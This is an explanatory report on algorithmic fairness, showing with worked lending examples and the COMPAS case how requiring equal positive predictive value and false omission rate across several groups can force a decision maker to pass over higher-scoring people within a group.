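# Why equal predictive value across several groups can force unfair treatment within a group

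## Calibrated scores, yes-or-no decisions and two kinds of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how decisions based on statistical predictions treat the people they affect. Banks, courts, hospitals and universities use such predictions to decide whom to lend to, detain, treat or admit. Researchers have proposed many mathematical conditions that a fair decision should meet, and most of them compare groups, such as men and women. One of the best known, sufficiency, requires a yes-or-no decision to have the same predictive value in every group. Among people who get a yes, the share who turn out to have the predicted outcome should be the same in every group, and the same should hold among people who get a no. Another kind of fairness applies within a single group, where a decision maker must not turn down one member while accepting another whose prospects are worse. A decision maker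 who has to meet sufficiency for several groups at once can end up breaking this rule.

### A lender and its scores

A bank has a model that gives each loan applicant a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. A college that predicts graduation, or a court that predicts new offences, is in the same position. Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 people in each, and the model gives only three different scores.

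| Score | Applicants in A | of whom repay | Applicants in B | of whom repay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 500 | 450 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 300 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 200 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 430 | 1,000 | 670 |

These scores are calibrated by group, which means that in every group, a share s of the people given score s has the predicted outcome. At a score of 0.6, 240 of 400 people in group A and 180 of 300 in group B repay, which is 60% in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that calibration matters because, if the same score meant different chances of the outcome in different groups, anyone using it would have an incentive to treat two people with that score differently because of their group.

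A model can be calibrated and still be useless for telling one member of a group from another. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. Here the outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 43% in A and 67% in B. A model that gave everyone their group's base rate as a score, 0.43 in A and 0.67 in B, would also be calibrated. In a calibrated group, the average score always equals the base rate.

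### What a cut-off does to calibration

The bank now has to accept or refuse each applicant. If it loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits on average from applicants who score above 0.5 and loses on those who score below. So it uses a threshold rule, accepting everyone above a cut-off score and refusing everyone below it. Here the cut-off is 0.5 for both groups.

The selection rate, the share of a group that the bank accepts, is then 50% in A and 80% in B. Two other rates measure how well the decisions predict repayment. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted people who have the predicted outcome, here repayment. It is 66% in A (330 of 500) and 79% in B (630 of 800). The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of refused people who have the predicted outcome, here those who would have repaid a loan. It is 20% in both groups (100 of 500 in A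 and 40 of 200 in B).

For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency requires every group to have the same PPV and the same FOR. The bank's rule fails this requirement because the PPV differs between groups, even though the scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone.

The PPVs differ because the accepted applicants' average scores differ. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proves that in any calibrated group, the PPV is the average score of the accepted applicants and the FOR is the average score of the refused. The bank's rule uses only score and group, so an accepted applicant with a score of 0.6 still has a 60% chance of repaying, and the PPV averages these chances over everyone the bank accepts. In A, the bank accepts four people at 0.6 for every one at 0.9. In B, it accepts three at 0.6 for every five at 0.9, so B has the higher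 PPV. The FORs are equal only because every refused applicant in both groups has the same score, 0.2.

Moving the cut-off does not help. If the bank accepts only applicants at 0.9, the PPV is 90% in both groups, but the refused applicants now have a mix of scores, and 340 of 900 would have repaid in A (38%) compared with 220 of 500 in B (44%). No other shared cut-off accepts some people and refuses others, so every shared cut-off in this example breaks one half of sufficiency. The problem is not unique to this example. Canetti and colleagues spread one group evenly over ten scores and put more of the other group at each higher score. The only shared cut-off that then equalises the PPV accepts only people with the top score.

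A better model would not fix this mismatch either, unless it predicted perfectly. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that the mismatch generally arises even when each score is the person's true probability. Inconsistent terminology has sometimes obscured this. Many writers use "sufficiency" for both scores and decisions, and a calibrated score satisfies the version for scores. "Predictive parity" means equal PPV alone in some papers and equal PPV and FOR in others, including Benger and Ligett's.

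Each rule gives a group a pair of values, a PPV and a FOR. For A, the cut-off at 0.5 gives a PPV of 66% and a FOR of 20%, and the higher cut-off gives 90% and 38%. A group's feasible set contains every pair that some rule can produce, including rules that use a lottery. The set's boundary consists of the pairs with the lowest FOR possible at each PPV. The feasible set for several groups contains only the pairs that all of them can reach.

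### Equal predictive value against equal error rates

Sufficiency became prominent largely through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, an investigation of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It argued that the tool's error rates showed bias against black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, COMPAS rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend within two years as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison and that a fair tool should have equal PPV and equal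 FOR. In ProPublica's data, the PPVs were close (63% for black and 59% for white defendants), but the FORs differed more (35% and 29%). These predictive values should be read with some caution. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that an error in constructing the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, which distorts predictive values but barely affects error rates.

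So each side had a respectable standard, and COMPAS did much better on Northpointe's than on ProPublica's. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment of the tool could have satisfied both. Her argument needs only the counts behind a yes-or-no decision. In the bank's terms, let p be a group's base rate, let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of defaulters whom the bank accepts, and let the false negative rate (FNR) be the share of repayers whom it refuses. Accepted repayers then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and accepted defaulters make up (1 − p) × FPR. But the PPV already fixes the ratio of defaulters to repayers among the accepted, at (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting the two together gives

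FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs can only be equal if their FNRs differ. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.75 for group A and 2.03 for group B, so a bank that equalised both the PPV and the FNR would accept defaulters from B at 2.7 times the rate for A. Chouldechova reports base rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants in the COMPAS data, so at least one error rate had to differ between them wherever the PPVs matched.

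*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) identifies two narrow cases in which the identity allows equal PPV and equal error rates to coexist: the decision maker accepts nobody who has the outcome, or nobody who lacks it. If the FOR must also match, which makes the requirement full sufficiency, the only decisions left are those that perfectly separate people who have the outcome from people who lack it.

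Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off. They showed that calibration within groups and two kinds of balance can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first kind of balance requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and the second requires the same for people who lack it. Both fail in the lending example. Repayers average 0.57 in A and 0.78 in B, and defaulters average 0.32 in A and 0.45 in B.

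Matsui Smola and Smola give this short form of the proof. Suppose that in both groups, people with the outcome have an average score of x and people without it have an average score of y. Calibration makes each group's base rate p equal to its average score, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y in each group. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's shows that the difference in base rates equals itself multiplied by (x − y). If the base rates differ, x − y must be 1. Scores run only from 0 to 1, so everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone without it has a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even if the conditions hold only approximately, the data must be close to one of two special cases, equal base rates or perfect prediction.

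Matsui Smola and Smola recall that researchers on educational and employment tests had already proposed several definitions of a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s and found that they could not all hold at once. The COMPAS dispute added a public case in which equal predictive value conflicted with equal error rates. Outside special cases, anyone who wants one of them exactly has to give up the other.

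### Fairness inside a group

Both rivals compare groups, but an applicant may care more about how she is treated compared with others in her own group. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) defines this second kind of fairness, within-group fairness, as the condition that no accepted person has a lower score than a refused person of the same group. An inversion is a pair of people who break this condition. For example, a bank would create an inversion if it refused someone in group B with a score of 0.9 and lent to someone in group B with a score of 0.6. Baumann and colleagues expect most people to find this unfair.

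(Their formula is slightly stricter than their wording, since it requires every accepted person to score strictly higher than every refused one. That makes little difference with the continuous scores they assume. With three scores, ties are everywhere, and the looser wording has the advantage that the bank may hold a lottery among applicants at the same score without wronging any of them.)

Every threshold rule satisfies within-group fairness, even if the bank sets a different cut-off for each group. Accepting a member of A with a score of 0.6 while refusing a member of B with the same score may be objectionable on other grounds, but it is not an inversion, because the two people belong to different groups. An upper-bound threshold accepts everyone below a cut-off score and refuses everyone above it, so every accepted person has a lower score than every refused person in the group. Baumann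 and colleagues call this an extreme form of within-group unfairness. Other rules fall between these two extremes, depending on how many inversions they produce.

The comparison is between scores because the bank has only scores when it decides. A refused applicant with a score of 0.9 might have defaulted, and an accepted one with a score of 0.6 might repay. The refused applicant is complaining that, by the bank's own estimate, it had more reason to lend to her.

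Who can complain of unfair treatment depends on whether acceptance is a benefit or a harm. In lending it is a benefit, so the complaint belongs to the good prospect who is passed over for a loan. Courts in Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. There the predicted outcome is a new offence and "acceptance" means detention, so in an inversion the court releases a high-risk defendant while detaining a lower-risk defendant from the same group. The detained defendant can complain, and perhaps so can anyone the released defendant goes on to harm.

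The bank's shared cut-off at 0.5 produces no inversions in either group, but it fails sufficiency. To meet sufficiency, the bank would have to change whom it accepts in at least one group by some means other than moving the shared cut-off. How does having to satisfy sufficiency for several groups at once affect fairness within each group?

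## Which predictive values a single group can reach

To meet sufficiency, the bank needs one PPV and one FOR that it can produce in every group. It therefore has to know which pairs it can produce in each group. Simple counting rules out some pairs, and the group's scores rule out more.

### The accounting identity

Everyone who would repay a loan is either among the people the bank accepts or among those it refuses. In group A, with the cut-off at 0.5, the 330 repayers among the accepted and the 100 among the refused add up to the group's 430. Dividing such a count by the size of the group gives an identity that holds for any group and any rule:

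base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR.

Baumann and colleagues write the equation in numbers of people, and Benger and Ligett write it in shares. It follows from counting alone, so it holds whether or not the scores are calibrated. The bank only has to accept at least one person and refuse at least one, because otherwise the PPV or the FOR is undefined.

The base rate is thus a weighted average of the PPV and the FOR and always lies between them, which rules out many combinations of the two. Group B has a base rate of 67%, so the bank can give it group A's PPV of 66% only if more than 67% of the people it refuses in B would have repaid.

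Solving the identity for the selection rate gives

selection rate = (base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR).

For group A this is (0.43 − 0.20) / (0.66 − 0.20), or 50%, as expected. Once the bank fixes a group's PPV and FOR, the share of the group it accepts is also fixed. The one exception is when the PPV equals the FOR. Both then equal the base rate, and any selection rate is possible. The bank could get this result by ignoring the scores and accepting people at random.

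Each pair is a point on a graph with the PPV on the horizontal axis and the FOR on the vertical axis. All the pairs with the same selection rate lie on a downward-sloping straight line through the point where both values equal the base rate. At a selection rate of 50%, each percentage point the bank gains in PPV lowers the FOR by one point, and at 80% by four points. As long as the number of loans stays the same, anything that raises the PPV also lowers the FOR, so the bank does not have to choose between a high PPV and a low FOR.

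### Accepting from the top

The scores determine how far the bank can move along its line. A new group, C, has numbers that are easy to check by hand.

| Score | Applicants in C | of whom repay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 |

Suppose the bank will make 500 loans in this group. Because the scores are calibrated, the PPV is the average score of the people the bank accepts, so the bank gets the highest PPV by accepting the 500 highest scorers. It accepts all 300 applicants at 0.9 and allocates the other 200 loans by lottery among the 400 applicants at 0.5. On average, 270 + 100 = 370 of the 500 people it accepts repay, so the PPV is 0.74. Of the 500 people it refuses, 100 + 30 = 130 would have repaid on average, so the FOR is 0.26.

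Accepting the 500 people with the highest scores gives the bank the most expected repayers it can get from 500 loans. If a rule accepts someone at 0.5 and refuses someone at 0.9, the bank can swap the two. The number of loans stays the same, the accepted group gains 0.4 expected repayers, and the refused group loses 0.4. The bank can keep swapping until no refused person has a higher score than an accepted one, which means it is accepting the 500 highest scores.

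Benger and Ligett reach the same conclusion by recognising the problem as a standard exercise in optimisation, the fractional knapsack problem. The task is to fill a container of limited capacity with materials that can be divided into any amount, such as powders, so that the contents are worth as much as possible. The best method, which George Dantzig published in 1957, is to pack all of the material with the highest value per unit, then all of the next, and so on until the container is full. In lending, the capacity is the selection rate, each score level is a material, and the score is its value per unit. The container can fill up partway through only one material, so the bank needs a lottery at one score level at most.

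### Diluting the rule with a coin flip

The bank can also do worse than this on purpose. That would be perverse if C were its only group, but it may be the only way to match another group's predictive values.

Suppose the bank flips a fair coin for each applicant in C. On heads it follows the rule above, and on tails it ignores the score and accepts the applicant with 50% probability. It still makes 500 loans on average. An applicant at 0.9 now has a 75% chance of a loan, one at 0.5 has a 50% chance and one at 0.1 has a 25% chance. The bank accepts 225, 200 and 75 people at the three scores, and 310 of them repay. The PPV is 0.62 and the FOR is 0.38.

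Both values lie exactly halfway between those of the top-down rule (0.74 and 0.26) and the base rate of 0.5. This works because the two halves of the procedure accept the same share of people, so they contribute to the averages in proportion to how often the bank uses them. If the bank follows the top-down rule with probability w and ignores the scores otherwise, then

PPV = w × (top-down PPV) + (1 − w) × (base rate),

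and the same holds for the FOR. As w falls from 1 to 0, the pair slides along its line from the boundary to the point where both values equal the base rate. The bank can stop anywhere on the way, so every point in between is feasible. The same is true at every other selection rate. Mathematicians call a set of this kind star-convex, meaning that a straight line from one central point to any other point of the set never leaves it.

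Baumann and colleagues build the same set in vertical slices, holding the PPV fixed and varying the number of people accepted. Suppose the bank starts from the top-down rule for 500 loans, then refuses a random half of the applicants it had accepted. Of the 250 who remain, 185 repay, so the PPV is still 0.74. But the refused group now has 750 people, of whom 315 would have repaid, so the FOR has risen to 0.42. The more accepted applicants the bank refuses at random, the closer the FOR gets to the base rate. For each PPV, the possible FORs run from some lowest value up towards the base rate, so only the lowest value remains to be found.

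Baumann and colleagues also draw a mirror image of the set, in which the PPV lies below the base rate and the FOR above it. The bank reaches these values by swapping acceptances and refusals. If it refuses everyone in C at 0.9 and accepts everyone else, the PPV is 0.33 and the FOR is 0.9. Benger and Ligett leave this half out because relabelling the decisions supplies everything in it. The rest of this report follows them unless otherwise stated.

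### The formula for the boundary

The boundary is the path the pair takes as the bank, accepting from the top, raises its selection rate from just above 0 to just below 1. Let s be the score at which it has currently arrived, the lowest score of anyone it accepts. Everyone it accepts has a score of at least s, and those who score higher contribute something extra. Let c be the total of these extras, divided by the size of the group. To calculate it, take each score above s, multiply its distance from s by the share of the group that has it, and add up the results. If r is the selection rate, the average score of the accepted people is

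PPV = s + c/r.

When the bank has reached the applicants at 0.5 in group C, s is 0.5. The extras come from the 30% of the group at 0.9, who are each 0.4 above s, so c is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. At a selection rate of 50%, the PPV is 0.5 + 0.12/0.5 = 0.74, the same value we found above by counting.

Turning this equation round gives r = c/(PPV − s). If p is the base rate, as before, substituting this r into the accounting identity and solving for the FOR produces Benger and Ligett's boundary formula:

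FOR = ((p − c) × PPV − s × p) / (PPV − s − c).

The values of s and c change each time the bank moves down to a new score, so the boundary has several pieces (three for group C).

While the bank accepts only applicants at 0.9, the PPV stays at 0.9. The FOR falls from almost 0.5, when the bank makes hardly any loans, to 0.329, when it has accepted all 300 of them. This piece is a vertical line, and the formula does not apply to it.

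Among the applicants at 0.5, s is 0.5 and c is 0.12, and the formula becomes

FOR = (0.38 × PPV − 0.25) / (PPV − 0.62).

This piece is a curve, part of a hyperbola, and it covers PPVs from 0.9 down to 0.671.

Among the applicants with a score of 0.1, c is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.40, and the formula reduces to FOR = 0.1. The line is flat because everyone the bank still refuses has a score of 0.1. Along this line, the PPV falls from 0.671 towards the base rate of 0.5.

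| Whom the bank accepts in C | Selection rate | PPV | FOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of those at 0.9 | 15% | 0.900 | 0.429 |
| All at 0.9 | 30% | 0.900 | 0.329 |
| All at 0.9, a quarter at 0.5 | 40% | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| All at 0.9, half at 0.5 | 50% | 0.740 | 0.260 |
| All at 0.9 and 0.5 | 70% | 0.671 | 0.100 |
| All at 0.9 and 0.5, half at 0.1 | 85% | 0.571 | 0.100 |

Counting people confirms the formula. At a selection rate of 40%, the bank accepts 300 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying and 100 with a 0.5 chance. Of these 400 people, 270 + 50 = 320 repay, a share of 0.8. The 600 people it refuses include 150 + 30 = 180 repayers, a share of 0.3. The formula also gives (0.304 − 0.25) / 0.18 = 0.3. At a selection rate of 70%, the bank accepts 700 people, of whom 470 repay (0.671), and the 300 it refuses include 30 repayers (0.1). The curve and the flat line both give 0.1 at this rate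 because they describe the same rule there.

The PPV and the FOR never rise down the table. Each additional person the bank accepts scores no higher than anyone it has already accepted, so the PPV falls or stays the same. That person also scores at least as high as anyone the bank still refuses, so the FOR cannot rise either. Benger and Ligett also prove that the pieces of the boundary join into one unbroken curve. Along this curve, a lower FOR never comes with a higher PPV, so here the bank does face a trade-off between a high PPV, which it gets by lending to few people, and a low FOR, which it gets by lending to many.

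Medical statisticians had studied the same curve earlier. In *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, Shiu and Gatsonis (2008) plotted the PPV of a diagnostic test against what amounts to its FOR as the threshold for a positive result varies. Their curves can double back, so that a stricter threshold lowers the PPV. This happens, for example, when test results follow a bell curve among both sick and healthy people but are more spread out in one group. A very high result may then be a weaker sign of disease than a moderately high one. This cannot happen with calibrated scores, because a higher score by definition means a higher chance of the outcome.

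The set above the boundary is usually not convex, so the bank cannot always reach a point midway between two pairs it can reach. In group C, the two plain cut-offs give the (PPV, FOR) pairs (0.9, 0.329) and (0.671, 0.1). The point midway between them, a PPV of 0.786 with a FOR of 0.214, is out of reach because the lowest FOR available at that PPV is 0.293. Flipping a coin to decide which cut-off to apply to each applicant gives (0.74, 0.26) instead, since the lower cut-off admits more people and so counts for more in the PPV.

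*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) describes the pairs of error rates that a group can reach. Unlike the set of reachable predictive values, this set is convex, so it contains the midpoint of any two of its points. The difference comes from the denominators. The share of defaulters whom the bank accepts is always a share of the same 500 defaulters. It is 6% under the higher cut-off, 46% under the lower one and 26% under the coin flip, exactly halfway. The PPV is a share of the people accepted, and their number changes with the rule.

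### Inside the boundary, someone is passed over

A threshold rule, with a lottery at the cut-off score if necessary, is the same as accepting from the top. Every threshold rule therefore gives a pair on the boundary, never one inside it.

The swapping argument also implies that any pair inside the boundary requires an inversion, in which the bank accepts someone while refusing a higher scorer from the same group. This is because the pair fixes the selection rate, and at that rate the accepted people have a lower average score than they could have.

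The bank can't reach the pair (0.62, 0.38) in group C without passing over some people for others who are less likely to repay, though it has some choice about whom to pass over. The coin-flip rule refuses 75 people at 0.9 and accepts 75 at 0.1. The bank could instead accept nobody at 0.1, 350 people at 0.5 and only 150 of the 300 at 0.9. It would again make 500 loans and expect 310 people to repay. In every combination that works, the number refused at 0.9 and the number accepted at 0.1 add up to 150, because the bank has to lose 60 expected repayers compared with the top-down rule, and each of these people accounts for 0.4 of that loss.

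The bank could disguise such a rule by replacing its original scores with 0.62 for everyone the rule accepts and 0.38 for everyone it refuses. The new scores are calibrated, and a cut-off at 0.5 reproduces the decisions, so the bank appears to be using a threshold rule. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this is possible for any rule whose PPV is at least as high as the cut-off and whose FOR is below it. But the refused applicant whose original score was 0.9 is still just as likely to repay. Claims about boundaries and inversions make sense only relative to the most detailed scores the bank has.

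In group C, a plain cut-off produces only two points on the boundary, the corners with selection rates of 30% and 70%. At every other point on this boundary, the bank has to use a lottery that accepts some people and refuses others with the same score. This lottery creates no inversion. The two cut-offs that the bank tried in group A are likewise corners of A's boundary.

### Finitely many scores or a continuous range

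Whether the boundary requires lotteries depends on how the scores are distributed, and the two main papers on sufficiency make different assumptions about this. Baumann and colleagues assume that each group is very large and has people at every score from 0 to 1. Benger and Ligett assume that only finitely many scores occur, with at least two in each group. They don't restrict the scores otherwise, so two groups may have no scores in common.

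A group whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 fits Baumann and colleagues' assumption. Its base rate is 0.5, like C's. With a cut-off at t, the average score is (1 + t)/2 among people accepted and t/2 among those refused. The FOR on the boundary is therefore the PPV minus 0.5, and the boundary is a straight line from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0.5). Each point on it comes from a plain cut-off without a lottery, since practically nobody has a score exactly equal to t.

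The range of this boundary also differs from C's. In the evenly spread group, the bank can push the PPV arbitrarily close to 1 by lending only to people with scores near 1, and the FOR arbitrarily close to 0 by refusing only people with scores near 0. No rule can raise a group's PPV above its highest score or lower its FOR below its lowest score, so in C the PPV can never exceed 0.9 and the FOR can never fall below 0.1. In the extreme case, a model gives everyone in a group the same score, the base rate. The feasible set is then a single point, and the bank can only choose borrowers at random.

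Finitely many scores are the more realistic assumption for many systems. Canetti and colleagues adopt it because tools such as COMPAS, with its ten scores, work that way, and Benger and Ligett also call it common in practice. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) provide a theoretical reason as well. Their *Distribution-free binary classification* proves that, even with unlimited data, a method can guarantee calibration without assumptions about how the data are distributed only if its scores divide people into a countable number of classes. Methods that sort people into bins can meet this condition, but methods that pass a model's output through a fitted smooth curve do not. A countable number can be infinite, so the theorem does not require finitely many scores, but binning produces them.

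Treating scores as continuous, as Baumann and colleagues do, is still a reasonable approximation when a model produces many different values. In credit data with 200 score bins, Benger and Ligett find that the boundary looks almost smooth, and a lottery within one small bin affects few people. The assumption that every group has people at all scores from 0 to 1 is harder to defend. If the best applicants in some group have a score of 0.7, finer scores below 0.7 cannot give that group a PPV of 0.8, so a bank that needs equal PPV across groups must keep it at 0.7 or below in every group.

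## How adding groups shrinks the set of possible rules, sometimes to nothing

A bank can satisfy sufficiency with a different rule for each group, as long as every rule produces the same PPV and the same FOR. Such rules exist only if the feasible sets of all the groups share at least one point.

### Where the sets overlap

Group A has a base rate of 43% and group B has one of 67%. In each group, the base rate lies between the PPV and the FOR, so a PPV that works in both groups must be above 0.67, and a FOR that works in both must be below 0.43. The groups' highest and lowest scores set the limits on the other side. Benger and Ligett combine these limits for two groups, and they take the same form for any number:

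highest base rate < PPV ≤ smallest of the groups' highest scores,

largest of the groups' lowest scores ≤ FOR < lowest base rate.

This assumes that the base rates differ. If they are all equal, the bank can always satisfy sufficiency by lending at random.

For A and B, the limits leave a rectangle with PPVs from 0.67 to 0.9 and FORs from 0.2 to 0.43. Part of this rectangle cannot be achieved, because a common pair must also lie on or above both boundaries. At a PPV of 0.75, the lowest possible FOR is 0.35 in A and 0.2 in B, so a bank that wants this PPV in both groups must accept a FOR of at least 0.35.

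The bank can produce the pair (0.75, 0.35), where 0.75 is the repayment rate among borrowers and 0.35 is the rate at which refused applicants would have repaid. In A, it lends to all 100 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying and to 100 of the 400 with a 0.6 chance. Of these 200 borrowers, 150 repay, and of the 800 people it refuses, 280 would have repaid. In B, it makes 800 loans, of which 600 are repaid, and refuses 200 people, of whom 70 would have repaid. The shared cut-off at 0.5 also led to 800 loans in B, but 630 of those borrowers repaid, so to match A the bank has to choose its borrowers in B less well than it could.

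At each PPV, the lower edge of the overlap is the higher of the two boundaries. This is A's boundary up to a PPV of 0.83, where the two cross at a FOR of 0.37, and B's after that. The overlap ends at a PPV of 0.883, where the lowest possible FOR in B reaches A's base rate. Other pairs of boundaries can cross more than once, and one of Benger and Ligett's examples has four crossings.

Baumann and colleagues' graph has a second area of overlap, where the mirrored sets meet and the accepted people in each group have a lower average score than the refused. The mirrored sets never help a bank that has no ordinary solution. Swapping acceptances and refusals in all groups turns (0.75, 0.35) into (0.35, 0.75), so either both areas contain a solution or neither does. The bank also cannot use an ordinary pair in one group and a mirrored pair in another, because the PPV would be above the FOR in one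 group and below it in the other.

### A test for two groups

With two groups, the bank can tell whether a solution exists from four numbers. The highest score in the group with the lower base rate must be above the other group's base rate, and the lowest score in the group with the higher base rate must be below the other group's base rate.

Both conditions are necessary because of the limits above. A has to reach a PPV above 0.67, so someone in A must score above 0.67. B has to reach a FOR below 0.43, so someone in B must score below 0.43.

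The conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the bank aims for a PPV just above 0.67. In B, it lends to almost everyone and refuses only a few people with the lowest score, so the PPV is barely above B's base rate and the FOR is 0.2. In A, it lends to people whose average score is just above 0.67, which is possible because some applicants in A score 0.9. That average is above A's base rate of 0.43, so the average among the people it refuses must be below 0.43. Both groups can therefore combine this PPV with a FOR below 0.43. If the two FORs differ, the bank can raise the lower one to match the other by randomly refusing some accepted applicants in that group, which leaves the PPV unchanged.

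Canetti and colleagues give the simplest case in which the test fails, a model that gives everyone their group's base rate as a score. Each group's feasible set is then a single point, so two groups with different base rates cannot have the same PPV unless the bank accepts nobody from one of them. A similar argument applies to the FOR. So no general method can turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal PPVs or equal FORs. Canetti and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and it does not show how often real scores fail the test.

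To exclude such cases, Canetti and colleagues introduce a condition they call niceness, which requires the same scores to occur in every group. Nice scores with at least two values always pass the test for two groups, because the highest score is above both base rates and the lowest is below both. Baumann and colleagues assume that there are people at every score from 0 to 1, and such scores also always pass for two groups.

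### A test for any number of groups

The test for many groups works because a bank can always do worse. If it can produce some PPV and FOR in a group, it can also produce any lower PPV with any higher FOR, as long as the base rate stays between them. This is because the boundary never falls as the PPV rises, and the bank can always move from the boundary to a higher FOR.

A common solution exists exactly when the bank can divide each group into two sets of people, one with an average score above the highest base rate of all the groups and the other with an average score below the lowest. Any common solution meets this condition, because its PPV is above the highest base rate and its FOR is below the lowest. Conversely, suppose the bank can divide each group this way, with PPVs and FORs that may differ between groups. It can then take the lowest of these PPVs and the highest of these FORs.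 It can produce this pair in every group, because the pair is no better than the one it already found for that group.

To check a group, the bank only needs to look at the point on the group's boundary where the PPV is just above the highest base rate. If the lowest possible FOR is too high there, it is also too high at every larger PPV.

For the groups with the highest and lowest base rates, this is the same as the test for two groups. For a group in between, the test is harder to pass than it is in any pair. The group only needs a high enough PPV when paired with a group that has a higher base rate, and only a low enough FOR when paired with one that has a lower base rate. With all three groups, a single division of its members has to achieve both.

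Whether a group with a base rate between the highest and lowest passes depends only on its own scores and those two rates. If every set of three groups has a common solution, then all the groups together have one. A bank with fifty groups whose base rates differ can take the two groups with the highest and lowest rates and check each of the other 48 against them.

A rougher check uses only the variance of a group's scores, which is their average squared distance from the group's base rate, p. If M is the highest base rate among the groups and m is the lowest, the variance would be (M − p)(p − m) if everyone in the group scored exactly M or m. Moving the two averages further apart, or spreading the scores around them, can only increase the variance. No solution exists if any group's variance is smaller than this, though a group with a larger variance may still fail the full test.

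### Three groups with no common rule

An example with three groups, called Low, Middle and High, shows how this can go wrong. The table gives the share of each group with each score.

| Score | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 25% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.5 | none | 90% | none |
| 0.1 | 75% | 5% | 25% |
| Base rate | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If Low and High were the only groups, a shared cut-off at 0.5 would solve the bank's problem. Everyone the bank accepted would score 0.9 and everyone it refused would score 0.1, so both groups would have a PPV of 0.9 and a FOR of 0.1. The other two pairs also pass the test, because each group has scores of 0.9 and 0.1, which lie outside the range of base rates.

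| Groups | PPVs in the overlap | FORs in the overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low and High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Low and Middle | 0.5 to 0.522 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Middle and High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.478 to 0.5 |
| All three | none | none |

A solution for all three groups needs a PPV above 0.7 and a FOR below 0.3, and the bank cannot achieve both in Middle. Suppose Middle has 1,000 members. To get a PPV of 0.7 with the lowest possible FOR, the bank accepts all 50 people at 0.9 and 50 of the 900 at 0.5. Of these 100 people, 45 + 25 = 70 repay. The 900 people it refuses include 425 + 5 = 430 who would have repaid, so the FOR is 0.478. To bring the FOR below 0.3, the bank must refuse very few people at 0.5, which lowers the PPV to less than 0.522. The variance check is a quicker way to show that no solution exists, since Middle's scores have a variance of 0.016 and the check requires at least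 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

This happens because the model barely distinguishes between Middle's members. Suppose better data allow the bank to give 30% of them a score of 0.9, 40% a score of 0.5 and 30% a score of 0.1. Middle then has the same distribution of scores as group C, whose lowest possible FOR is 0.2 at a PPV of 0.7. A small common set reappears, with PPVs between 0.7 and 0.8 and FORs between 0.2 and 0.3. It is roughly triangular because the lowest possible FOR in Middle rises to 0.3 as the PPV rises to 0.8.

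How much better do the data have to be? If a share t of Middle scores 0.9, the same share scores 0.1 and everyone else scores 0.5, the lowest FOR at a PPV of 0.7 is

FOR = (0.5 − 1.4t) / (1 − 2t),

as long as t is no more than a third. This is below 0.3 only if t is above 0.25. More than half of Middle must therefore have one of the two extreme scores before the three groups can share a PPV and a FOR.

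Even then, the bank has little freedom. At a PPV of 0.74 and a FOR of 0.26, a pair in the small common set, it has to accept 8% of Low, 50% of Middle and 92% of High. With the shared cut-off, it accepted 25% of Low and 75% of High.

Neither of the assumptions that guarantee a solution for two groups prevents this failure. To make the scores nice, the bank can move a few people in Low and in High to 0.5, taking equal numbers from 0.9 and 0.1 to keep the base rates the same. All three groups then have the same three scores, but Middle is unchanged. The failure can also occur with full-range scores. If 90% of Middle score 0.5 or very close to it and the other 10% are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the lowest FOR at a PPV of 0.7 is about 0.487.

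Equal PPVs alone would be possible here. Canetti and colleagues prove that, with nice scores, a bank can equalise the PPV across any number of groups, at any value between the highest base rate and the highest score. The difficulty arises when the FOR must also match.

### Is it the number of groups that matters?

Baumann and colleagues observe that the common set shrinks as a decision maker considers more groups, assuming that the groups' base rates and boundaries differ. It can shrink to "an area of size 0", and then no rule satisfies sufficiency. Benger and Ligett, who work out the details for two groups, warn that exact solutions may fail more often in practice as the number of groups grows. They suggest looking instead for rules that keep the differences small.

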